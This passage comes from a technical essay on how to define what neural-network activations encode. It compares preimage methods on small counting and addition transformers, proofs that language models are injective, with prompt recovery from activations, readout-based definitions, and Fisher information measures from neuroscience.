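The MLP changes the distances between activations, but it can't have added information about the input, because its output depends only on the activation it receives. Mutual information would therefore show no gain at this step, while the preimage at ε = 0.1 narrows from "three or four g's" to "three g's". The preimage is more informative here for following how the network computes its answer, since later layers can use a large difference more easily than a small one.

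In the second layer, the head at the colon attends to the target letter and copies information from it. Every sample in the preimage of this head's output still has a count of 3, but the target can now be c, m or another letter. The network has kept the count and largely discarded the identity of the target letter, which is no longer needed.

The activation still carries some information about the letter. For a string with five m's, every sample up to a distance of about 0.035 has either m or t as its target. Beyond that, other letters appear, while the count stays at 5 until at least 0.075. The first sample with six occurrences is at 0.124. So this activation encodes the count and something about the letter at ε = 0.03, and the count but not the letter at ε = 0.1.

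Huang and colleagues checked this account with activation patching. They changed one letter before the bar to change the count, then copied head outputs from the altered string into a run on the original. Replacing either the first-layer head's output at the target letter or the second-layer head's output at the colon accounted for the whole effect on the prediction. After one was replaced, replacing the other made almost no difference. We would expect this if the count travels along a single route from the target letter to the colon.

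However, the samples in the colon's preimage also had roughly the same length as the query. Length is a clue to the count because longer strings contain more of each letter on average. Each letter's count is drawn independently and uniformly from 1 to 9, so the correlation between one letter's count and the total is about 0.58. The patching test could not detect any use of length, because changing a single letter doesn't change the length.

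When the researchers instead copied activations from random strings with different counts, they found that approximate counts gathered at the colon and the bar also influenced the answer, as did position information. Testing with single-letter changes had made the network's algorithm look simpler than it is.

### Adding three-digit numbers

The addition network reads strings such as "362+405=" one character at a time and writes the three- or four-digit answer. It has two layers with four heads each, and its activations consist of only 32 numbers. It correctly answers 98.01% of test sums that were not in its training data.

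The network has to produce the first digit of the answer at the equals sign. Three of the four heads in the first layer encode one or both of the hundreds digits. The fourth encodes, at least roughly, the tens digits, which the network needs for the carry. In one example, where the hundreds digits are 6 and 8, the preimage of the combined activation contains sums with those hundreds digits in either order and the same carry from the tens.

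Preimages can also show information that attention weights do not. In another sum, the fourth head attends almost entirely to the second number's tens digit, an 8. The other tens digit is at least 4 throughout the preimage, so the activation encodes that there is a carry as well as the 8. When Huang and colleagues tried sums with a smaller digit in that place, the activations were far from the original. The head would have attended differently if that digit were smaller, so its lack of attention to the digit indicates that the digit is not small.

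The preimages also revealed a flaw in the network. The ones digits do not reliably influence the first digit of the answer, though they need to when the tens digits add up to 9. In 347 + 256, for example, the carry from 7 + 6 changes the first digit of the answer from 5 to 6. All of the network's mistakes are on sums of this kind. It gets 80.06% of them right in the test set, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These sums make up a tenth of all sums, so an error rate of about 20% on them accounts for the network's total error rate of 2%. This pattern of mistakes is the best evidence for the interpretation in either task, because the set of sums the network gets wrong does not depend on D or ε.

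Patching supported the rest of the account. For each digit of the answer, the researchers replaced head outputs with those from a sum that differed in only one decimal place. Almost all of the effect came from the heads already identified from the preimages. No other head contributed more than 5.92% of the total.

To add two numbers, the network only needs the sum of the two digits in each place, and the preimages show whether it also encodes the individual digits. In one case the digits are 2 and 5, and problems with other digits that add up to 7 have activations far from the query activation, so the activation encodes the two digits separately. In another case, the tens digits in the preimage are 7 and 2, 6 and 3, 1 and 8, or 5 and 4, which have only their sum of 9 in common. A sufficiently flexible probe for the sum would succeed in both cases, so its score would not distinguish them.

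Huang and colleagues found an encoding of the sum alone for just one sum, 9. They suggest that the network treats these inputs alike because the carry then depends on the ones digits. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Whether an activation encodes two separate digits or only their sum also depends on the threshold ε. In 920 + 878, the tens digits are 2 and 7. At one head in the second layer, all samples up to a distance of 0.016 have these tens digits. Other pairs that add up to 9 appear from 0.030 onwards, and no pair with a different sum appears below 0.25. The activation therefore encodes both digits at ε = 0.02 but only their sum at ε = 0.1. Regardless of ε, the activation changes less when the digits change but still add up to 9 than when their sum changes.

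### Choosing the threshold

Looking only at the inputs with the most similar activations, without a threshold, can mislead. An example is the activation at the plus sign, which has almost no effect on the answer. For 982 + 347, the closest samples begin with 986, 985 and 989, followed by 890 and 891 at a distance of 0.003. From these alone, a reader would conclude that the activation encodes the digits 9 and 8, but 180 and 402 are almost as close, at 0.005 and 0.007.

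Every activation has nearest neighbours, and they will often have something in common even if the differences between them are too small to matter.

A threshold avoids this problem, but someone has to choose it. The earlier example of 550 + 737, which had three readings at different thresholds, shows how much the reading depends on that choice. The table lists the distances at which new combinations of hundreds digits first appear among the samples Huang and colleagues print.

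| Distance | New hundreds digits | What the activation encodes at this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 5 and 7, in that order | The first number begins with 5 and the second with 7 |
| 0.009 | 7 and 5 | One number begins with 5 and the other with 7 |
| 0.073 | 5 and 6, in either order | One begins with 5 and the other with 6 or 7 |
| 0.102 to 0.106 | 5 and 8, in either order | One begins with 5 and the other with 6, 7 or 8 |
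| 0.126 to 0.146 | 5 with 1, 9 or another 5 | One begins with 5 |
| 0.383 | 6 and 8 | Neither number has to begin with 5 |

The researchers use a threshold of 0.1 in the rest of the study. This value falls between two of the readings they describe, "5 and 7 in either order" and "a 5". At 0.1, the activation encodes that one number begins with 5 and the other with 6 or 7, which is a less natural description than either of those.

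Their claim that the threshold affects only how detailed the description is follows from the definition. But the difference in detail can be large. At the plus sign, raising the threshold reduces the description from "the first number begins with 9 and 8" to nothing. Someone trying to work out how the network adds would then reach a different conclusion about whether this site matters.

The order in which details disappear as ε increases, however, depends on the network. In 550 + 737, the order of the two digits disappears first, and addition doesn't need it. In the counting network, the colon's activation loses the letter before it loses the count. The definition doesn't guarantee this. If the activation had varied more with the count's letter than with the count itself, raising ε would have removed the count first.

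The researchers choose the threshold ε after looking at the samples and adjust it if the resulting algorithm is implausible, so a coherent preimage is not independent evidence that the network uses the concept. If the network used a combination of digits that we can't describe simply, a researcher looking for coherence would probably choose an ε that gave a more familiar combination.

But they had limited room for adjustment. They used a single threshold, ε = 0.1, at every site in both networks, and they tested the resulting accounts by patching. Some of their results also hold over a wide range of thresholds, which is a better reason to trust an interpretation than its coherence. For example, after the MLP in the counting network, any ε between 0.016 and 0.158 gives a count of seven for the printed samples.

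The researchers also gave samples from the addition network to Claude 3, a language model, along with three worked examples of human interpretations. Its descriptions included the main information at almost every site, though it sometimes wrote that a pattern always held when there were counterexamples. So another reader can find most of the patterns the researchers found, but only in samples the researchers had selected with their own threshold.

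A researcher could instead set the threshold by replacing the query activation with activations at increasing distances from it and seeing when the output begins to change. That distance would depend on the direction of the change, so a single ε might not be enough. Huang and colleagues say the threshold should reflect differences the model can probably detect, but they do not measure this directly.

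### What the distance assumes

Dividing the distance by the length of the query activation makes thresholds comparable between layers, whose activations differ in size. But it also makes the result depend on anything all the activations at a site share.

Suppose the activation in the worked example with the features c, s and n were z = 10 + c + 0.05s + n. The added 10 is the same for every input, and a later layer could subtract it. But it raises the query's activation to 11.05, and every input's activation is within 1.05 of that, which is less than a tenth of 11.05. At ε = 0.1 the preimage therefore contains all eight inputs, and the verdict is that the activation encodes nothing. Without the added 10, the same D and ε give the verdict "exactly one of c and n".

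Replacing the activation at the plus sign with its average barely changed the output, so later layers do not rely on the small differences between activations there. The small distances alone would not show that the activation is useless, because the activations could share a large constant part and differ in a small part that later layers use.

Huang and Hahn describe how treating every direction alike can also hide information. If one part of an activation is much larger than another, the distance depends almost entirely on the larger part. That may be reasonable if the smaller part doesn't matter, but attention heads usually read only a fraction of the activation, which may be the part that barely affects the distance.

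They solve this by dividing the activation into parts that are as independent of one another as possible and finding a separate preimage for each. In GPT-2, for example, one part encodes the current word and another its position in the text. They still adjust the cosine similarity threshold to the case. It is usually 0.85, but they lower it to 0.7 when they find too few samples, and in one case raise it to 0.99 to show that an activation encodes position quite precisely.

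The value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing D. When Huang and colleagues moved from the small networks to GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions, very few samples came within 0.1 under the normalised Euclidean distance. They switched to cosine distance and kept the threshold at 0.1. Keeping the Euclidean distance and raising the threshold to 0.4 led to the same interpretations.

### Valid inputs

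By comparison, there is little to dispute about X, the set of inputs, in either task. The addition network was trained on a random three quarters of all the sums it could be given, so the training data, the inputs that fit the task's template and the inputs it would receive in use are nearly the same set. The counting task has far more possible strings, but a short rule determines which are valid.

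Even so, some of the decoder's samples are outside X. At the plus sign, the decoder generated a sum beginning with 013, although every number in the task is at least 100. One sample in the preimage for a count of five contains four different letters, although every valid string contains three. InversionView checks a sample's distance but not whether the sample is valid.

These mistakes did not affect the conclusions, because the string with four letters also has a count of five, and at the plus sign every valid sum was in the preimage anyway. But if an invalid sample lacked a property, we would wrongly conclude that the activation does not encode that property. A few lines of code could filter out invalid sums and strings of letters, but we have no comparable rule for deciding which English sentences a language model should have to distinguish.

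## Recovering the whole input from an activation

A language model distinguishes all inputs if any difference between two activations counts, however small. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves this for decoder-only transformers, in which each position in a text receives information only from itself and earlier positions. With probability one, the function from a prompt to the activation at its last token is injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce the same activation. So, in principle, anyone with a copy of the model could work out the entire prompt from that one activation.

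This suggests defining what an activation represents by what can be recovered from it, rather than by which input changes would alter it.

### Why two prompts almost never share an activation

The example with three binary features shows the idea of the proof. The activation is z = uc + vs + wn, where u, v and w are the network's parameters. With u = w = 1, the inputs (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) had the same activation. But this happens only when u = w, which has probability zero if we draw the parameters at random from a continuous distribution. Every other pair of inputs also has the same activation only if the parameters satisfy some exact equation. There are only 28 pairs, so the probability that any two inputs have the same activation is also zero.

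For a transformer with parameters θ and two prompts p and q, Nikolaou and colleagues consider the squared distance between the last-token activations:

h(θ) = ‖r(p; θ) − r(q; θ)‖²

This function is real-analytic, meaning a power series gives its exact value around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane, so it is enough to find one setting of the parameters at which p and q have different activations. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, a network that only adds a token vector and a position vector gives them different activations. If they differ only in earlier tokens, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, there are finitely many pairs, and the result holds for all prompts at once.

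The proof shows that the probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps. This holds because a step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but almost never flattens it into a set with no volume.

Two activations can still become extremely close. Suppose training minimises (u − w)²/2 with a step size of 0.1. Each step multiplies the difference between u and w by 0.8, so after 100 steps it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its initial value. The activations of (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) still differ, and the function is still injective, but for practical purposes the activation no longer depends on which of c and n is 1.

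The proof also requires every component of the network to be real-analytic. That excludes ReLU, a common function with a corner at zero, but all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use smooth alternatives. One can easily build a counterexample by hand, for instance by giving two words in the vocabulary the same vector, but random initialisation has probability zero of producing one.

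### Searching for collisions

The researchers measured how close activations come to each other in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code, and compared the last-token activations of all 5 billion pairs. They tested models from six families and found no collisions. The table gives the smallest Euclidean distance between any two prompts' activations in four of the models.

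| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because another table in the paper gives 1.274 for Llama and 1.136 for Mistral. The distances are also not divided by the length of the activations, so they may be larger in later layers only because the activations there are longer.

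For Llama and Mistral, the closest pairs were almost identical pieces of Python code, usually differing only in the number of blank lines at the end. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. For Gemma3-1B, this produced more than 343 billion pairs, and again none collided.

They also tried prompts that should all lead to the same next word. Each of 10,000 prompts began with a different passage from Wikipedia and ended with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The model predicts "dog" every time, but in Llama's last layer no two activations were closer than 6.227. So the activation that produces "dog" still depends on the Wikipedia passage, even though the passage is irrelevant to the answer.

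### Rebuilding a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. It needs a copy of the model and the activations at every position in one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that activation. It then keeps that token and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V attempts.

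To save time, SipIt represents the unknown token as a continuous vector, adjusts the vector to bring the resulting activation closer to the observed one, and tries the real tokens nearest to it. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2's activations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. SipIt also recovered random strings of tokens, slightly faster than it recovered sentences.

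These results are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that a single activation holds the whole prompt. When SipIt reaches the last token of a twenty-token prompt, it has already recovered the other nineteen, so it uses the last activation only to choose among about 50,000 possible tokens. Someone with the last activation alone would have to choose among about 10^94 possible prompts. The theorem implies that only one of them matches, but the researchers leave finding it efficiently to future work. *Rep2Text* (2025) tries to recover text from a single last-token activation.

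### The exact preimage

When ε = 0, injectivity means that each preimage contains only the query, so the activation encodes everything that distinguishes the query from any other prompt. This is true of the last-token activation in both the first and last layers, so the exact definition can't distinguish what they encode. The theorem also covers networks with random parameters, so under this definition an untrained network would encode a sentence's topic, tone and grammatical subject as fully as a trained one.

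*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows that, under the same assumptions, different prompts also almost surely give different next-token probabilities. By the exact definition, the probabilities that make "dog" the next word therefore encode the whole Wikipedia passage.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the cause. By the same reasoning, a probe's success shows only that this kind of probe can extract the information, since the information is always present.

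A positive threshold avoids the problem only if the input space is suitable. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, trained a small GPT-2 and measured the distance from each last-layer activation to its nearest neighbour in a collection of texts. For 99% of the prompts, this distance was more than about a fifth of the average length of an activation vector. With the normalised Euclidean distance and ε = 0.1, as in the addition network, nearly every preimage in such a collection would contain only the query. Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty with GPT-2. X has to contain close variants of the query, because unrelated texts differ in too many ways at once to show which differences an activation ignores.

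### Limited precision

The theorem treats parameters and activations as real numbers with infinitely many digits. Von Strauss points out that parameters on a computer can take only finitely many values, so the part of the proof about training doesn't strictly apply. That part also doesn't cover common practices such as clipping, which limits the size of a training step.

Counting shows that a real model can't be injective on all its inputs. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues observe in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that finite precision leaves only finitely many distinguishable vectors, and infer that prompts of a given length can't produce every long output. The same reasoning applies to prompts and activations. A last-token activation in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each there are at most 2^65,536 different activations. Each prompt token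 is one of about 128,000, or about 17 bits, so there are more 3,900-token prompts than activations. Llama accepts much longer prompts, so some prompts must share an activation. But almost all of these prompts are gibberish, and counting doesn't show whether any two natural texts share one.

Von Strauss found no collisions when he ran Llama and Qwen models at 16-bit precision on prompts from film reviews and web pages. He still found none after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. His rounding spaced the allowed values evenly across a range set by the largest number in the layer, so any number smaller than about a fifteenth of the largest became zero. He acknowledges that a few extreme values can make the rounding coarser than necessary.

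Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they had rounded the parameters and left the activations at higher precision. Rounding the parameters produces a slightly different network, which can be just as injective, whereas rounding the activations can make nearby ones identical. Von Strauss proves that rounding the activations cannot cause a collision if it moves each one by less than half the smallest distance between any two.

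Injectivity also depends on X being the set of token sequences up to a maximum length. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that the parts of a transformer are not injective when their inputs can be arbitrary vectors, and that language models are invertible only if we restrict the inputs. If we gave GPT-2 20 arbitrary vectors in place of the vectors for 20 tokens, the input would contain 15,360 numbers, while the last activation has only 768. No continuous function can give every such input a different activation.

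### Starting from a readout

*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) defines what an activation represents by what can be recovered from it. A readout π is any procedure that extracts a signal from an activation, and an activation z represents a signal y if π(z) = y. The signal might be the whole input, a category such as "dog", or anything else that interests the researcher. The readout representation of y is the set of all activations from which π extracts y.

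A preimage is a set of inputs that belong to one activation, while a readout representation is a set of activations that belong to one signal. This set can include activations that no input would ever produce. To measure how large it is for an input x, Onoo and colleagues define its representation size:

r = max{D(z, f(x)) : π(z) is within t of x}

This is the farthest an activation can be from the one x produces while the readout still recovers x. The tolerance t applies to the recovered input, unlike ε, which applies to the activation.

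Their readout is feature inversion, which searches for the input whose activation most closely matches the given one. For images, the search makes 10,000 small adjustments to an untrained image-generating network, whose structure favours smooth pictures over noisy ones. For text, it starts with a mixture of tokens at each position, adjusts the mixtures, and then picks the token with the largest share in each. The search covers every picture the generator can produce, or every token sequence of a given length.

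Onoo and colleagues computed the activations of 64 photographs in VGG19, an image classifier, and added random noise to those activations before trying to recover the images. They used correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two vectors, to measure how far the noise moved the activations. In the lower to middle layers, they recovered images to within 0.1 of the original pixels from activations moved by 0.7. Moving an activation that far requires noise with ten times its variance.

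The representation size was 0.81 in the first layer, 0.73 at the start of the third of VGG19's five blocks, 0.40 at the start of the fourth and 0.11 at the start of the fifth. Part of this could come from the image generator, which removes some noise. When the researchers added noise directly to the photographs and used the generator without VGG19, the size was 0.32. The generator therefore can't be the whole explanation for the lower layers, but it could be for the deepest ones.

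Results for language models were less consistent. In the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m, Onoo and colleagues recovered nearly all the tokens from activations displaced by up to 0.7. For GPT-2, they did much better than chance but did not recover the text accurately. SipIt recovers GPT-2's prompts exactly from activations without added noise, so those activations do contain the information. The noise may have destroyed it, or the search may have failed to find it.

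### Distant activations with the same content

An image can survive this much noise because only a small part of the noise lies in the direction of any one other image's activation. Suppose the readout picks the input whose activation is nearest to the noisy one. It wrongly picks another input only if the noise moves the activation more than halfway towards that input's activation, so only the noise in that direction matters. If each coordinate receives noise of typical size σ, the noise has a total length of about σ√d in d dimensions, but its component in any given direction is only about σ. For VGG19's usual input, the layer at the start of the third block has about 800,000 dimensions, so the noise is roughly 900 times longer than its typical component towards any one other input's activation.

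By the same rule, SipIt is guaranteed to recover the right token if the error in each activation is less than half the smallest distance between candidates. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which the error points straight at the nearest wrong candidate. Random noise almost never points that way.

The distance between two activations may not measure how much their content differs. An activation displaced by 0.7 can still yield the same image, while a real change to the image might move the activation less. If the threshold for equivalence is loose enough to include the noisy activation, two different images could also count as equivalent.

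A defender of the preimage definition could reply that no image produces the noisy activations, and the definition compares only activations that inputs in X produce. Distance may be a better guide among those. This reply answers the objection for preimages, but not for methods that edit activations. For example, replacing an activation with an average can create one that no input would produce, and its distance from the original may be a poor measure of what was lost.

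Onoo and colleagues suggest that representation size also reflects how well a network has learned to handle an image. In their comparison of eight correctly classified and eight misclassified photographs, the correctly classified ones had larger sizes. Images of pure noise had a size of zero in every layer. The zeros could come from VGG19 itself or from the readout, because the image generator is biased against producing noise. Their check without the generator used the 64 photographs, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

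### The rope and the snake

This definition allows for error because a readout can be wrong. Onoo and colleagues consider a person who sees a rope and reports a snake. X is the set of natural scenes, the person's report is the readout, and a separate reference function gives the true category of the object. The brain activity represents a snake because the readout is "snake", and this is a misrepresentation because the reference function gives "rope".

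The readout definition avoids the disjunction problem, in which the content becomes "a rope or a snake", because the researcher specifies the correct answer separately.

The drawback is that the content depends on the choice of readout. A decoder that reconstructs images from the same brain activity might produce a picture of a rope. The activity would then represent a rope under one readout and a snake under the other, and the definition favours neither. It requires only that the readout be right about at least two inputs with different true signals. A readout that identified one rope and one snake correctly, and was wrong about every other scene, would qualify.

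Dreams are also a problem for the formal definition. If a sleeping person dreams of a dog, the readout gives "dog" and the reference function gives "no stimulus", so the definition counts the dream as a misrepresentation. Onoo and colleagues say that strictly it isn't one. That seems right, since a dream isn't a mistaken report about the sleeper's surroundings, but the definition needs another condition to exclude dreams.

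### Information the network may never use

One argument for sensitivity is that recovery depends too much on the power of the readout. SipIt can run the model thousands of times to find an input that matches an activation exactly, and feature inversion works in a similar way. The network itself passes the activation through its remaining layers only once, so a difference of 0.001 in Llama's first layer may be enough to identify a prompt yet have no noticeable effect on what Llama writes. If the readout has unlimited power, recoverability has the same defect as the exact preimage, because every last-token activation would count as representing its whole prompt, even in an untrained network.

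But a preimage doesn't show what the network uses either, because a later layer might amplify a difference smaller than ε. The growing distances in the table are consistent with such amplification but don't establish it, because attention also brings in information from other positions. Settling the question requires an intervention such as activation patching.

Defenders of recoverability can also restrict the readout. Onoo and colleagues leave π open, so it could be the rest of the network, which would make the readout exactly as powerful as the network. We would still have to decide which part of the output to count. If π gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, injectivity applies again and each activation represents its entire prompt. If π gives only the most likely token, the 10,000 activations from the prompts about the fox all represent only "dog". This second choice leaves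 out anything the model has worked out for use later in the text.

A compromise is to ask how much of the recoverable information lies in directions that affect the model's predictions. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses gradients to estimate the directions in which a small change to an activation most affects the prediction error. Information recoverable only from the other directions is present in the activation, but small changes along those directions would have little effect on the next-token prediction.

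## Sensitivity of neurons to small changes in a stimulus

A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, whereas an artificial network normally computes the same activation every time it receives the same input. Neuroscientists can measure this variation and use it as a standard for when two responses count as different, which the preimage definition lacks. A change to the stimulus is detectable if it shifts the response by more than this variation. Neuroscientists have long used this idea to work out what neurons encode, usually by considering very small changes.

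### Fisher information

Suppose a stimulus x has several features, such as brightness and orientation, and produces a response r in a group of neurons. The average response is f(x). The Jacobian J(x) is a table of slopes, in which each entry gives the rate at which one neuron's average response changes as one feature changes. If the noise is Gaussian and its covariance Σ is the same for every stimulus, the Fisher information at x is the matrix

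F(x) = J(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ J(x)

The covariance records how much each neuron's response varies and how far the neurons vary together. Fisher information is therefore high where the slopes are steep and the noise is small. For a small change δ in the stimulus,

d′² = δᵀ F(x) δ

where d′ is the distance between the two average responses in standard deviations of the noise. At d′ = 1, an ideal observer who sees one response and has to say which of two equally likely stimuli produced it is right about 69% of the time. If we take this as the limit of detection, the smallest detectable change in a single feature is 1/√F, with the other features held fixed. The Cramér–Rao bound gives the same number another meaning: no unbiased estimate of the feature from one response can have a standard deviation below 1/√F.

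For example, two neurons might have average responses 3a and 0.1b, where a and b are features of the stimulus, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The slopes are 3 and 0.1, so the Fisher information is 9 for a and 0.01 for b. The smallest detectable change is a third of a unit of a, or 10 units of b, so the neurons seem far more sensitive to a.

### What counts as an equal step

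If we now measure b in units 100 times larger, one unit of b changes the response by 10, so its Fisher information is 100 and the neurons seem more sensitive to b than to a. The smallest detectable change in b is now 0.1 units, the same physical change as before. Only the ranking of the two features has changed, because it compares one unit of a with one unit of b. If a is brightness and b is orientation, nothing about the neurons determines how much brightness is equivalent to one degree of orientation.

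One could instead treat two changes as equal in size if each is the smallest that a person notices, or if each is the same fraction of how much its feature varies among the stimuli. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for a and 100 for b, in b's original units. Then a typical change in a shifts the response by 3 standard deviations of the noise, and a typical change in b shifts it by 10. Scaling by variation in this way gives a ranking that depends on which stimuli we include but not on the units.

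The preimage doesn't have this problem with units, because it is a set of inputs, and changing the units of b doesn't change which inputs are in it. With ε = 1 and the Euclidean distance between average responses, the preimage of the response to a = b = 0 extends a third of a unit either way in a and 10 units either way in b. If X contains only values of b between −5 and 5, the response doesn't narrow down b at all. If b ranges from −1,000 to 1,000, the response narrows it to a hundredth of that range. How much the response narrows down b therefore depends on the choice of X, just as the Fisher information about b depended on the choice of units.

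Using Fisher information also involves a choice of X, because it compares a stimulus only with others arbitrarily close to it. Suppose one neuron's average response is x and another's is |x|, both with unit noise. Their slopes have the same size everywhere except at zero, where |x| has no slope, so their Fisher information is the same everywhere else. But the second neuron has the same average response to −5 and 5. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a bell-shaped tuning curve and a steadily rising one that have equal Fisher information, though we can tell whether the stimulus is above or below zero only from the rising one.

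### Why Fisher information does not add up to mutual information

We would like to know how much each stimulus contributes to the mutual information between stimuli and responses. Fisher information has a value for each stimulus, but averaging these values doesn't give the mutual information. We can see why from the change of units, which multiplied the Fisher information for b by 10,000 without changing how much the response reduced our uncertainty about b.

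There is an approximate relation between the two when noise is low. According to Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*, the approximation becomes very inaccurate when noise is high, and it gives minus infinity when the stimulus has more dimensions than there are neurons. They derive an exact relation instead. Add Gaussian noise with variance γ to the stimulus, and let F_γ be the Fisher information that the response carries about this blurred stimulus. Then

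I(R; X) = ½ ∫ E[tr F_γ] dγ

where the integral runs from zero to infinity, E is the average over blurred stimuli, and tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. With little blur, F_γ reflects fine distinctions between stimuli. With more blur, only coarse distinctions remain.

For example, let x be Gaussian with variance 1, and let the response be x plus noise with variance 1. The definitions then give F_γ = 1 / ((1 + γ)(1 + 2γ)), which is 1 without blur and 1/6 at γ = 1. Half the integral of F_γ over γ is ½ ln 2, or half a bit, which equals the mutual information.

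Laquitaine and colleagues calculate what one stimulus contributes to the mutual information by averaging only over blurred versions of that stimulus. They require that the contributions average to the mutual information, are never negative, and add up properly when there are several responses. They also require that changing a neuron's response to one stimulus has almost no effect on the contributions of distant stimuli. None of the four earlier decompositions they examine meets this last condition. When they gave a model neuron a second peak at x = 6, the earlier measures changed across the whole range of stimuli, while theirs changed only near the new peak.

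Their measure also depends on which stimuli are common. In one test, a model neuron's response was x plus noise, so its Fisher information was the same everywhere. When the stimuli clustered around −1 and 1, the new measure was highest at 0, where a small change in the stimulus most affects which cluster it seems to come from. In another test, they showed handwritten digits to 49 simulated neurons, each responding to a small patch of the image. For the same neurons, Fisher information produced a blob at each neuron's patch, whereas the new measure was highest along the edges of the digits because it takes into account what digits usually look like.

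Azeglio and colleagues give a practical reason to take the usual stimuli into account. Neuroscientists often compute Fisher information from a model fitted to recordings. If the animal saw only natural images, the recordings hardly constrain how the model responds to changes that natural images don't contain. Fisher information includes the model's sensitivity to those changes too, so it can depend on arbitrary details of the fitted model.

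The new measure partly solves the problem of units. In the example with responses 3a and 0.1b, suppose a and b are independent and Gaussian, with the standard deviations of 1 and 100 given above. Whatever the units, the responses carry about 1.7 bits about a and 3.3 bits about b. But the units matter again when one neuron responds to both features. Suppose its average response is a + b, and a, b and the noise in the response all have variance 1. The response carries about 0.79 bits, split equally between the features. If we measure b in units a thousand times smaller, its values become a thousand times larger, and the added noise blurs b much less than a. The share of a rises to about 0.50 bits and that of b falls to 0.29, although both features still contribute equally to the response.

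Laquitaine and colleagues concede that they haven't proved that their decomposition is the only one that meets their requirements. The later paper by Azeglio and colleagues derives a unique measure from conditions on how distances between stimuli should shrink as the stimuli become blurred. However, the derivation assumes coordinates in which the blur is equal in every direction, so someone still has to decide what counts as an equal step.

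### Comparing sensitivities between brains and networks

Researchers often compare two networks, or two brains, by checking whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, instead compare sensitivities to small input changes. They choose a family of these changes, average the Fisher information for them over a dataset, and measure how far apart the resulting matrices are.

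In principle, two systems can have the same activation on every tested input but differ in sensitivity. Suppose a researcher tests only whole numbers, and the two systems compute x and x + sin(2πx). Their activations are identical at those inputs, but their slopes there are 1 and about 7.3. Conversely, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani prove that adding a constant to the activations around some of the inputs leaves every slope unchanged, although it can make the activations look very different from the original system's.

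Their experiments give less clear evidence on whether this matters in practice. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and tried to match the layers of networks that differed only in their random starting points. Comparing activations with a standard measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), identified the right layer 94.4% of the time, while comparing sensitivities did so 93.8% of the time at best.

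They also compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. They computed the distortions for which the two groups' sensitivities differed most. These distortions also affected the groups differently on new images and in networks that hadn't been used to compute them. This is good evidence that the two kinds of training produce different sensitivities. But measures of activations also separated the groups, so this isn't a case of networks having similar activations but different sensitivities.

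The researchers come closest to such a case with recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The recordings, from the Allen Brain Observatory, show how neurons respond to striped patterns with six orientations, five stripe widths and four stripe positions. For each recording, the researchers looked for the most similar recording from another mouse and checked whether it came from the same brain area, or from the same depth within the primary visual cortex.

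| What had to match | Chance | Fisher information | Activations (CKA) | Slopes without the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain area | 16.7% | 45.8% | 28.8% | 22.2% |
| Depth in the primary visual cortex | 25.0% | 46.6% | 48.3% | 29.3% |

Fisher information identified the brain area much more often than activations did, so recordings with similar average responses can still differ in how well they distinguish stimuli. But Fisher information also included how responses varied between repetitions, while the activation measure used only average responses. The advantage depended on this information about noise. Without it, slopes did worse than activations on both tasks, so the result doesn't show that slopes are more informative.

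The changes weren't very small either. The six orientations were 30 degrees apart, and the researchers estimated the slope at each one from its two neighbours, which were 60 degrees apart.

The units of measurement had little effect on the main comparison. The researchers measured orientation in radians, stripe width on a logarithmic scale and position on the dataset's own scale, without standardising them. Changing a unit rescales both matrices in the same way, and the distance measure they used to compare matrices almost entirely cancels this out. The choice of features mattered more. Ignoring orientation raised the success rate for brain areas from 45.8% to 50.0%, and ignoring stripe width raised the rate for depth from 46.6% to 56.9%. The best results may be partly due to luck, since the researchers tried seven combinations of features.

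### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

Pohl and colleagues separate four kinds of evidence that a response represents a feature: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. They define sensitivity as the mutual information between the response and the feature, divided by the feature's entropy, so it doesn't measure how much the response changes.

Let s represent whether an apple is ripe, and n whether its packaging is red or green. The two variables are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose a brain area's response is r = s + 0.01n, without noise.

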